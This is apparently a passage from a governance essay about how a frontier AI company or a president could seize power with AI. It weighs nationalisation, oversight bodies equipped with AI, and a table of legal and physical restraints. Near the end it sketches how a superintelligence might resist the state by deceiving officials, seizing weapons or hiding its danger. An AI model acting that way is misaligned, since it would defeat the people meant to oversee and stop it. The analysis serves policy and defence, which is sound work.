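Nationalisation would remove an obstacle to this kind of coup. A president who wants AI for mass surveillance now has to find a company willing to provide it, and a company that refuses can go to court. If he controlled the only frontier developer, he would need only obedient officials. Seizing a company to stop its leader from becoming a Hyperpower might therefore give the country's leader that chance instead.

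In a comment on the escape velocity post, its author argues that the outcome depends on how close the race is, and that if OpenAI and Anthropic stay level, the group most likely to dominate is a few people in the American government together with key developers at those companies. The author agrees with another commenter that a faster transition makes a company more likely to end up in control. This seems right, because a government with more time can use more of its powers. It also means that slowing AI down makes a takeover by a company less likely but does little to prevent one by a president.

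### Strong AI for courts, legislatures and the press

Boaz Barak proposes giving oversight bodies, journalists and ordinary citizens strong AI to deal with two dangers. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he observes that legislatures and courts have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive branch, and they may be unable to restrain an executive that works at the speed of AI. He also warns that current laws do not anticipate what AI can do, such as identifying people in anonymous data or automating important decisions on a huge scale.

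A congressional committee could use AI to compare a company's public statements with thousands of internal records. With the same tools, a judge could search the evidence in days, and a newspaper could trace payments the company had spread across many small firms. People would notice a threat sooner and might find it easier to agree that it is real. AI would do less to speed up action against the company, because witnesses would still need time to testify and someone would still have to enforce the ruling.

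These institutions would not need as much AI as the company, since finding one forged record takes less work than running a conspiracy. But they would need models of similar quality from another supplier, because a court that used a company's AI to investigate that company would have no independent check. Barak opposes measures that reduce competition between AI providers, and competition is essential here because it gives the court another supplier.

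### The case for public ownership

A publicly owned AI lab could be that supplier. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders propose that the government take over the two companies if investors abandon them. The government would run their research like the national laboratories, under congressional supervision. Local or regional public bodies would run the data centres like water or electricity utilities. Executives and investors would get no generous payout, and researchers would get civil service pay.

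Schneier and Sanders point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI labs. They expect public ownership to make models more transparent and to end the wasteful competition to train ever larger ones.

But their plan is for companies that fail, and a company close to becoming a Hyperpower would be extremely successful. Investors would fight a takeover, compensating them could be extremely expensive, and the company's researchers might leave for a competitor that paid better. Anthropic's stock market listing in November also means investors have not abandoned it.

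Public ownership would work better against a Hyperpower if the government created or bought one lab and left its competitors in private hands. Courts and legislators would then have a model that no private company controlled, and the president would not control all frontier AI. Dividing authority over the lab between Congress and an independent board would add some protection. If the state instead absorbed every frontier company, it would end the competition that makes each of them replaceable.

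### Which restraints would still work

With today's AI, a determined American government could stop any frontier company. The company's staff would probably obey a lawful order, and if they didn't, police could enter its offices. The table compares this with a company whose leader controls superintelligence and refuses to give it up.

| Restraint | Today | Against superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
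| Antitrust law | Works, but takes years | Almost certainly too slow |
| Procurement bans | Work if another supplier has a similar model | Fail if the government cannot defend itself without the company |
| Orders to switch off a model | Work within hours | Fail unless someone can enforce them |
| Cutting off chips and electricity | Works, at a high cost to customers | May work until the company has its own supplies or many hidden copies |
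| Arrest or nationalisation | Works if the courts allow it | May work early; fails if the AI can deceive or defeat the people sent to do it |
| Foreign sabotage | Possible, but risks war | Likely to fail once the company has strong defences |
| Oversight bodies with their own AI | Largely untried | Helps only if their AI is nearly as good |

Legal restraints could fail before AGI exists. AI that automated AI research might give a company a decisive lead within months, before a court could rule or a new law could take effect. The company would still be easy to stop physically, because it would depend on people to guard its buildings and supply its electricity, and those people would obey the police.

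Physical restraints should last longer. Even a superintelligence would at first run on chips in known buildings, and it could not immediately build a private army. To resist the state, it would have to persuade or deceive officials, take control of their weapons, or keep them unaware of the danger until it had built weapons of its own. This would probably take AI at least as general as AGI, and defeating a state that had kept its own strong AI might take superintelligence.

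The government would have its best chance to stop a company after AI begins to automate research but before officials depend on that company's systems. That period could be short, and the evidence during it might be ambiguous. Inspectors inside the companies could tell officials when it had begun. A law passed in advance could let officials order a temporary halt and require a court to review the order within days, so that a president could not use it to punish his critics.
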